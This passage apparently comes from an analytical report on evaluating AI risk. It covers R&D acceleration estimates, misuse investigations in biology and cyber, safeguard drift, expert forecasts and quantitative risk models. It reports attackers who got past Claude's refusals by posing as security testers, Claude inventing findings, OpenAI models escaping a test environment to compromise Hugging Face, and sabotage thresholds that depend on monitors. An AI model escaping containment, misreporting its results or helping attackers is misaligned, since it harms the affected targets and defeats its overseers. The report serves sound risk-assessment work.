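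Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate, which falls within the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

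The estimated acceleration depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's figure from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders who see only released models would underestimate the acceleration. But when METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

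An index with a constant bias can still measure a trend correctly, because the bias cancels out when you compare scores from different dates. The measured trend will be wrong if the bias changes, for instance if a company starts training more on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. One point on the index doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of useful ability in two models, as the Epoch comparison shows.

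Cotra tries to reconcile a doubling of progress with the much larger speed-ups that staff report. Capabilities grow through better methods as well as more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work about six times as fast (2.5²). Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. That is close to the staff's 12, but both figures in the comparison are uncertain, and a different assumption about the importance of experiments would change Cotra's estimate a lot.

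The greatest weakness of METR's assessment is that outsiders can't check it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR's judgment is worth more than a company's own estimate, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence still involves tasks with clear answers.

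### Trials of research teams

We still lack a comparison of the same kind of research done with and without the newest models. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 was a start, although everyone in it had AI and worked on one eight-hour task that a program could score. A fuller trial would give teams several weeks and let them choose some of their own experiments. Experts who didn't know which teams had which model would grade the results.

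Short tasks could still supply much of the evidence about speed. METR's estimate of the noise in human completion times corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting an *r*-fold speed-up, the number of tasks needed in each arm is roughly:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.78² / (ln *r*)²

Detecting a doubling of speed would take about 20 tasks per arm, while detecting a 25% gain would take about 190. These figures assume that everyone finishes, that the two arms get equally long tasks, and that different people do them. Whole research projects vary and cost far more, so a developer could probably afford to run only a few.

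The organizers would have to fix the list of tasks before anyone knew which ones allowed AI, so that participants couldn't withhold the tasks where AI helps most. They would also need to pay people enough to work without AI. Recruiting for an arm with last year's model would be easier, but a threshold with an older baseline would still require some comparison with people who have no AI.

If a developer repeated the trial with each major generation of models, it could check whether time horizons, index scores and staff estimates rise along with the measured speed-up. Because the results would be commercially sensitive, the developer might show them in full only to a regulator or outside reviewer. It could still publish the size of the speed-up and its error bar without revealing how its researchers achieved it.

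## Observation of deployed models: misuse reports and incidents

Question sets, trials, cyber ranges and agent benchmarks are all meant to predict an outcome outside the test, which testers call the criterion. The criterion for a college's algebra placement test is the student's grade in calculus, and a college can collect hundreds of those grades a year. Dangerous capability tests are meant to predict severe harm, which is so rare that nobody can check virology scores, for example, against a record of AI-assisted pandemics.

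Safeguards also distort the incident record. Developers add them when a model scores high on dangerous capability tests, so the most capable models may have the fewest recorded incidents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of it involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger and better guarded Fable and Mythos, except for one case of copying a model's abilities. Someone who only compared test scores with incidents might wrongly conclude that capability makes a model safer.

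Most of the available evidence therefore comes from less severe events, such as break-ins and suspicious research.

### Five biology investigations

Anthropic's report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The scientists got around the controls that block users in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries.

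| Research | Help from Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya virus to spread better and evade immunity | Later edited the research write-ups | Blocked the original grant application; the users' platform then sent such requests to other companies' models |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Study design, data analysis and writing, over thousands of messages | Confined the researcher to weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
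| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the proposed work would weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimizing them | Helped build both | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computational work, and progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague | Mostly allowed it |

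Investigators discovered the chikungunya case in May 2026, when they looked into who had sent a request that a classifier had blocked. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules, so the same research from a permitted country might have continued.

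None of the five cases shows that anyone was building a weapon. Research on how a virus evades immunity can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Engadget's own summary overstated the evidence by describing the models as "being used to develop biological weapons". Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, was more alarmed than Anthropic and called them "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

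Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search gives some idea of how common worrying cases are, but only among institutions Anthropic already had reason to watch.

The cases are good evidence that scientists with laboratories and state support want these models enough to evade restrictions. They are much weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. Opus 5 may have saved a virologist weeks of work on grant applications, but writing them may not be what limits the research.

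### Attacks on computer systems

Cyber investigators have more evidence because a break-in can leave traces with both the victim and the AI company. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators built a system in which several copies of Claude carried out intrusions, mostly with publicly available security tools. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

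Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign against about 30 targets, with a "handful" of confirmed break-ins. From the speed and pattern of requests, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. If people would otherwise have done all of Claude's work, the operators needed only 10% to 20% of the usual labor. The saving was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its results. Capture-the-flag tasks don't measure this checking, because a program rejects a made-up flag immediately.

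OpenAI's investigators saw a more gradual change. The company's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups that added AI to their existing methods, including an apparent scam network in Cambodia that wanted to make fewer errors. In one case, OpenAI banned accounts that had tried to use ChatGPT to develop malware. According to *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminals after seeing them post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

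In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit got around the second login step in a widely used administration tool, though an attacker still needed a valid password. Google had high confidence that a model had helped because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). It didn't believe the model was its own, Gemini. The criminals planned a mass attack, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that their own mistakes probably interfered with it.

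Anthropic's September report describes more damaging attacks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. In another breach, they went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

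### Safeguards that change after release

Even if a developer's tests were accurate on release day, the product may not stay the same. SecureBio has begun running its BioTIER benchmark regularly on released models. BioTIER has 542 biology prompts, written by specialists with doctorates. Some are hazardous, and a model should refuse them for general users. The others are benign or close to the boundary, and a model should answer them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives these changes:

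| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, between two runs | 46% → 74% | Steady |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 to November 5, 2026 | Steady, near 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, during October 2026 | 88.5% → about 80% | Slight rise, already near 97% |

The share of hazardous prompts Grok didn't refuse rose from 11.5% to about 20%, an increase of roughly three-quarters. SecureBio traced the changes in Grok and Opus to filters the companies run around the models. A customer using the same named model in October and November could have quite different protection.

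A refusal score in a system card is therefore accurate only for the date of the test. If a developer argued at launch that its safeguards made the residual risk acceptable, it would have to retest them to keep that argument current. BioTIER can show that a safeguard has changed, but not how much the newly permitted answers would help someone cause harm.

### What investigators cannot see

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's sources of leads: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. All of them can miss careful people. The chikungunya platform used a service that kept no record of its conversations, and some attackers used stolen keys, so their requests looked like a legitimate customer's. People also divide work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that they may use different models at different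 stages, so no one developer sees the whole operation. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it on their own computers.

The statistics in misuse reports depend on what investigators can detect as well as what attackers do. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity had used AI to write malware. But malware may be easier to recognize than research on a target. Suppose half of attackers used a model to write malware and the other half used it for research, and the developer caught 60% of the malware writers and 20% of the researchers. Malware writers would then make up 75% of the banned accounts.

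Developers also decide what to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it found, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like. Laws could require fuller reporting, but some proposals are narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026 described in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, would require reports only for a short list of severe events, such as ten or more deaths, and only if they happened outside structured testing.

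A clean record is weak evidence about the rate of rare catastrophes. The rule of three applies to years as well as to test runs. After *T* years without a catastrophe, an average rate of up to 3/*T* a year is still plausible. One clean year is compatible with up to three catastrophes a year, and it would take 300 clean years to lower that limit to one a century. Dividing the one-year limit by a billion users gives a tiny risk per user, but the limit for all users together is still three catastrophes a year. The rule also assumes a constant rate, which may not hold when developers release stronger models every few months.

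### Had tests predicted what investigators saw?

In tests of models working alone, no model finished AISI's 32-step simulated network until April 2026, seven months after Anthropic detected the 2025 spying campaign. A developer that took failure on such a network as proof that models couldn't give attackers serious help would have been wrong, because the campaign's operators needed a model to do most of the work, not all of it. The campaign doesn't show how much the model added, though, since a state-sponsored group might have broken into the same few organizations without it.

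Exploit tests correctly showed that models could find and exploit software flaws, but this was only partly relevant to the attacks of 2026. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, used Claude to produce more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month. But most of the intrusions by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen or exposed credentials, which require no new exploit. Anthropic concluded that AI's help with the rest of an attack was a greater risk than its help with exploit development. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 was far behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, yet criminals did serious damage with models no stronger than Opus.

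For the zero-day exploit that Google found, a comparison is impossible. Google didn't identify the model, so nobody can look up its scores.

The bird flu case is consistent with earlier tests, in which models such as Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic judged that the weaker models in this case gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. However, Anthropic had run the tests and knew the results when it estimated the uplift, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an outside assessment would have been.

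In the poxvirus, venom and toxin cases, the main problem was that developers had planned for different threats. Much of the testing, and the classifier in these cases, focused on novices trying to make known weapons. Investigators found trained scientists, some working on new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. Even a perfect measurement of novice uplift would not have predicted this. In Kane's terms, these cases challenge the decision inference, which assumes that the tests cover every important threat.

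The strongest link between a test and a real system came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation escaped the test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI (2026) took this as evidence that capabilities seen in simulations "do apply in real-world settings".

That conclusion is sound as a rule-in claim, and the incident also shows the risk of ruling out a capability because a model failed a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, never solved AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, although a more capable unreleased model also took part in the July incident and may have done the hardest work. One incident can't provide a success rate for other companies' systems. The models were also running with reduced refusals, so the incident isn't evidence of what ordinary customers could have made them do.

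### Making the record more useful

Before release, developers could plan follow-up studies, as drug companies do for side effects that are too rare to appear in trials. A plan would set dates for repeating the safeguard tests and define what counts as serious misuse. It would also have investigators read a random sample of conversations that no classifier had flagged, because only those show what the classifiers miss. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require recurring evaluations, incident reports, audit logs and reassessment after material changes in performance.

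Shared incident data would need denominators: how many accounts and conversations each developer monitored, flagged and investigated, and how much traffic it couldn't see. Developers could then estimate how much misuse they had missed by comparing separate detection methods. Suppose classifiers find 40 malicious groups, outside intelligence partners find 30, and 12 groups are on both lists. If the methods are independent, the classifiers found about 12/30, or 40%, of all the groups, so the total is about 40/0.4, or 100. The two lists together contain 58 groups, which leaves about 42 undetected. The real number would probably be higher, because groups that hide well from one method tend to evade the other too.

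Developers should also write down, before release, what they expect to happen based on their test results. A useful prediction would name the model, the kind of user, the task and the period, such as "In the first six months, we will find no case in which this model breaks into a company's network without a person choosing the steps." Catastrophes are too rare to check such predictions against, but break-ins and evaded safeguards happen often enough. After a few releases, outsiders could see how well each test had predicted what people went on to do.

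## Expert forecasts and quantitative risk models

Researchers have to estimate how much a released model adds to the likelihood of a catastrophe, because catastrophes are too rare to measure this directly. Even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave most of the inputs to that estimate unknown. A trial can show that a model triples people's chance of completing a dangerous task, but not how many people will attempt it, how often they will try, or how much damage a success would cause.

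A simple equation combines these quantities:

expected harm per year = *N* × *a* × *p* × *D*

*N* is the number of people or groups who attempt the attack, *a* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average damage from a success. The harm an AI model adds is *N* × *a* × *p* × *D* with the model minus the same product without it.

An uplift trial measures only the change in *p*. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, each attacker tries once a year, and a success causes $10 million of damage:

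| Attackers | Successes per year without the model | Successes per year with it | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | $2 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | $200 million |
| 1,000 without the model, 2,000 with it | 10 | 60 | $500 million |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | $20 billion |

The uplift is threefold in every row, but the added harm differs by a factor of 10,000. In the third row, access to the model also draws in people who would once have thought the attack hopeless. A trial can't detect this effect if researchers recruit the participants.

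The number of attackers can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity, and argues that more non-great-power wars could raise all three. A model that was safe enough to release when such wars were rare might not be safe enough if they became more common.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

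In August 2025, Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, about its laboratory trial of novices. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were in. It asked what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The median answers were:

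| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. With groups this small, the differences between them could be partly chance.

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, but their forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. They mainly misjudged how hard the tasks are for beginners. They expected models to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3 (40/30), while the superforecasters expected a doubling. Hong and colleagues' statistical estimate for the core workflow was 1.32, with an interval wide enough to include both forecasts.

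The institute also asked how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

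### A curve from trial result to outbreak risk

The most useful part of the survey concerned trials that haven't happened. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to say how various results would change their estimate of the outbreak risk. The medians give a rough curve:

| Imagined success rate with AI models | Chance of a major outbreak in 2028 |
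|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% (against 5% with only the internet) | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Each extra percentage point of success in the trial adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. A fivefold uplift only slightly more than doubles the risk, which makes sense if much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents or from people who already have the skills. The forecasters also thought the trial was more strongly connected to the ability to make influenza than to an outbreak. To cause an outbreak, someone who can make a virus must also want to release it, avoid arrest, and have chosen one that spreads.

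The curve summarizes opinions and uses no data on outbreaks, and the opinions don't fit together very well. Before the results, the median forecasts were that 27% of the model group would succeed and that the outbreak risk was 0.3%. On the curve, a success rate of 25% corresponds to a risk of 0.7%. Part of the gap may be because the imagined trial had a lower success rate without AI, and so a larger uplift. The two medians may also come from different people.

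In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. If experts had followed this conditional forecast, their estimates would have risen to about 1.5%, yet the median in the later survey started at 0.3% again.

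The two surveys suggest that people who say "if a model passes this test, the risk is five times as high" may be expressing surprise at the idea of a model passing so soon, rather than a settled view of what the test measures. Once models pass, the test may seem less important. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, so they don't prove that anyone was inconsistent.

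The forecasters also expected models to match the virologists years later than actually happened, and then overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. These errors partly cancel in an estimate of risk, but such cancellation isn't reliable.

### A ransomware model, step by step

Researchers have tried to estimate each factor in the harm equation separately for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, from phishing by amateurs to spying by states. Each model divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. Most of the paper's main contributors work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization.

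The most fully documented case is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers get in through a software flaw, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand payment. Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm without AI:

1. Number of groups: They start with about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. They assume that 200 of these are skilled groups of about ten people, that 40% of the groups target companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups.
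2. Attempts: They settle on 200 per group per year, a compromise between three estimates. The lowest, 150, is based on how much work ten people can do. The highest, 400, is the number a group would need to collect a ransom about once a month and stay motivated.
3. Chance of success: The attack has nine steps that can fail, and the attackers have to complete all of them. The chances are 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 6.4%. The hardest step, at 50%, is getting malicious code to run on the company's machines.
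4. Damage: Recovery costs about $650,000. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the average victim pays $165,000. The total is roughly $0.8 million.

The expected harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. Little outside data is available to check this estimate. If all affiliates earned as much per person as these ten groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, which is at least close to one published estimate of $813 million for 2024.

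Murray and colleagues then tied each uncertain factor to scores on either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Estimators assessed each factor again, assuming that attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. One setting represents the best AI models of autumn 2025, and the other represents a model that can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

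Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware case, over two rounds with a discussion in between. It was too much work to repeat for all nine cases, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced estimates in the roles of five invented experts. Its most likely values for the ransomware case were:

| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
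| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $102 million | about $260 million | about $600 million |

With 2025 AI, the chance of success rises about 1.7-fold and each of the other factors rises by 20% or less. Together, these increases multiply the harm by about 2.5.

### How uncertain the result is

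For their AI estimates, Murray and colleagues gave every factor a range instead of multiplying single values, then looked at the spread of results from 100,000 random combinations. With the AI of 2025, the most likely total was $103 million a year, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With the stronger AI, it was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The products in the table are calculated the same way for all three cases, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the $103 million with the $102 million for attacks without AI. The $102 million is a simple product of most likely values. When several uncertain factors are multiplied, most results are low and a few are very high, so the most likely total can be far below the product of the most likely factors. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

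The results also depend heavily on who makes the estimates. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the human experts predicted much larger increases in total harm, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. The human estimates also had problems. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently having ignored that value, and another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult the benchmark task was.

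In two of the nine cases, AI appeared to reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's assessment that current tools would slow down skilled attackers. The other cause is an artefact of Claude's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the ranges for attacks without AI. This removed the high values and lowered the average.

Benchmark scores are a weak basis for estimating some factors. For example, the estimated ransom size depends on a Cybench score, though Murray and colleagues concede that the two are probably only weakly related. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that no existing cyber benchmark connects particular scores to concrete threats, such as whether an AI model could carry out a ransomware attack alone. The estimators therefore made the extrapolation inference themselves,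 separately for each factor.

The benchmarks are also out of date. Claude Mythos Preview saturated Cybench, so any factor tied to Cybench is already at its highest setting, and a newer, more capable AI model can't raise that factor further.

The risk model leaves out defenders' reactions and assumes that attackers can get past every safeguard. Both simplifications probably inflate the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and suggest using the estimates to compare and prioritize risks.

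### Thresholds from a tolerable risk

Most developers choose a capability threshold by asking which abilities would be alarming. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) described how this approach failed for his team at Anthropic. They tried to define the level of hacking ability that, combined with certain levels of planning and social engineering, would make a model dangerous, but they couldn't defend the combinations.

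A developer or regulator could instead start by deciding how much added risk is tolerable, then use a risk model to find the uplift that would cause it, and set the threshold at that uplift. Murray and colleagues argue that people will agree more easily on expected harm than on capabilities, because harm is more concrete. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set thresholds this way. These are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it.

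Suppose a government will tolerate a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly risk of a major outbreak, or one more outbreak every 500 years on average. On the forecasters' curve, this corresponds to a rise of about ten percentage points in the success rate in the laboratory trial. The threshold would then be a success rate of about 15% with AI models, compared with 5% without them.

Another published risk model would imply a much lower threshold. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk that a lone attacker or a group of up to five causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His six factors are how many people have various levels of training, what share could make a virus, what share would get past the other obstacles, how many would try, how likely a release is to spread, and how many people would die.

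Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because he assumed that the newly capable people were less likely to try than trained biologists. The ranges were wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after. Six experts and five superforecasters gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but they were reviewing his analysis, so their agreement is only partly independent.

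If risk rises in proportion to uplift, Righetti's estimate implies that an uplift of just over two percentage points, rather than ten, would add 0.2 points of yearly risk. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Righetti modelled a harder laboratory task, a smaller epidemic and a narrower set of attackers, and included help with planning. Still, the difference could determine whether a model is released. The 95% interval for uplift in Active Site's trial had an upper bound of 6.9 points, which would support a rule-out claim for the models of mid-2025 if the threshold were ten points, but not if it were two.

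Righetti also compared his estimate of the added risk, about 12,000 expected deaths a year, with OpenAI's definition of severe harm. At $8.75 million per life, a figure US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, those deaths amount to roughly $100 billion in harm, which he considers enough to meet the definition. But the 12,000 figure is an average over many years with no epidemic and a rare year with perhaps millions of deaths. OpenAI's definition covers only the size of a harm, so to derive a threshold from it, the company would also have to state the highest probability of such a harm it would accept.

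A threshold derived this way can also be too low to confirm by testing alone. Duvenaud's team measured how often a model succeeded at sabotage in single interactions, simulated a year's deployment with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and worked backwards to a threshold. If a year's deployment has 300,000 interactions and the developer will accept a 5% chance of any successful sabotage, the success rate per interaction has to be below about one in six million. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 18 million test runs with no successes. The developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as evidence that a monitor catches most attempts.

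Someone also has to choose the tolerable level of risk, because it can't be calculated. That level should apply to the whole industry rather than to each developer, because ten developers that each reached it could together create several times as much risk.

### Are written guesses better than unwritten ones?

Critics have good reason to distrust these numbers. Specialists misjudged a trial that was already running, had a known design and was only months from its outcome, so their estimates of an unprecedented attack in 2028 deserve even less confidence. The ransomware figure depends partly on assumptions about what would keep a criminal gang motivated. The "0.7%" is an estimate, though it can be mistaken for a measurement. Righetti himself points out that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

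Supporters reply that every release decision already depends on such guesses, because a developer that releases a model has implicitly judged that the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage are small enough. Murray and colleagues argue that writing the guesses down lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks there are 40 ransomware groups of this kind rather than 10 can change that number and see that the estimated harm quadruples, which isn't possible with a label like "moderate risk".

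The reply is a convincing reason to write the guesses down, but not to trust the total. These risk models estimate relative harm better than absolute harm. The 90% range for the number of ransomware groups runs from 1 to 40, which is far wider than the estimated effect of AI. If the same error applies with and without AI, it cancels in an estimate of how many times larger AI makes the harm, but not in an estimate of dollars or deaths. A threshold based on tolerable risk depends on the absolute figure, which is the least reliable part of the estimate.

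Supporters also point to nuclear power, where, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* notes, the US regulator uses expert estimates to assess the risks of plants. The comparison is limited because attackers, unlike faulty valves, study the safety system and look for ways around it. But the practice of tracing every route to an accident also works well for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes risk modeling as a complement to a safety case, since the model maps out the ways harm could occur and the safety case can then give reasons why each is unlikely.

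### Forecasts that reality can correct

A forecaster's record is the best reason to trust a forecast, but a record of predicting rare events takes a long time to build. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without an outbreak is only about 1.012 times as likely if the first expert is right as if the second is (0.997/0.985). It would take more than 240 such years for the evidence to favor the first expert by 19 to 1.

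Forecasters therefore need questions that resolve sooner, such as questions about trial results. The Forecasting Research Institute has already collected some forecasts of this kind. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the model group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Both forecasts may be too low, since SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models no longer make some of the mistakes that held participants back. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a trial with 77 people in the model group, chance alone would typically move the result by about three percentage points, so the forecasters' close agreement is a poor measure of how certain the outcome is.

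Researchers could also collect conditional forecasts before every major trial, as the institute did in 2025, and publish them before anyone sees the results. Experts would state what risk they would infer from an uplift of zero, five, ten or 20 points. A developer that later found an uplift of ten points would have a risk estimate that nobody had adjusted to suit the release. The same experts should answer again after the trial and explain any change from their forecasts. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether the way experts infer risk from trial results is stable, which the two surveys leave in doubt.

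Predictions about attacks themselves are useful too. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur. These can be scored only after that attack happens, so it would help to add predictions about foiled plots and smaller attacks, which could probably be scored sooner.

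The number of attackers and their rate of failure may be the hardest inputs to improve. Murray and colleagues found little public information about failed attempts, because criminals advertise their successes and victims often keep quiet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a database of past cyber operations that consistently records the attackers' capabilities, aims and constraints, the target's defences and the outcome. AI developers could contribute some of the missing data, because their investigators see attempts that no victim notices. If they recorded how many banned groups were attempting ransomware, and at which step each got stuck, counts could replace several of the guesses behind the $102 million figure.

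## How developers argue from results to release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before it has good data on attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. Opus 4 had done better on biology tests than earlier models, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold for those safeguards. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. The new safeguards on the product blocked only help with certain tasks in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

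A "cannot rule out" standard shifts the burden of proof. If a model counts as safe until someone shows it's dangerous, a developer with poor tests can release any model. For Opus 4, the stricter safeguards applied unless the evidence showed they were unnecessary, so poor tests became a reason for more protection.

How likely a model must be to be dangerous before safeguards are worth adding depends on what they cost and how much harm they would prevent. Suppose they cost $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, so a developer that is 98% sure its model is harmless would still be right to add them.

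One drawback is that the developer then has less reason to find out whether the model needed the safeguards. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. The classification also carries over to later models. Anthropic applies CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, to Mythos 5.1 largely because the model is more capable than earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as having reached it.

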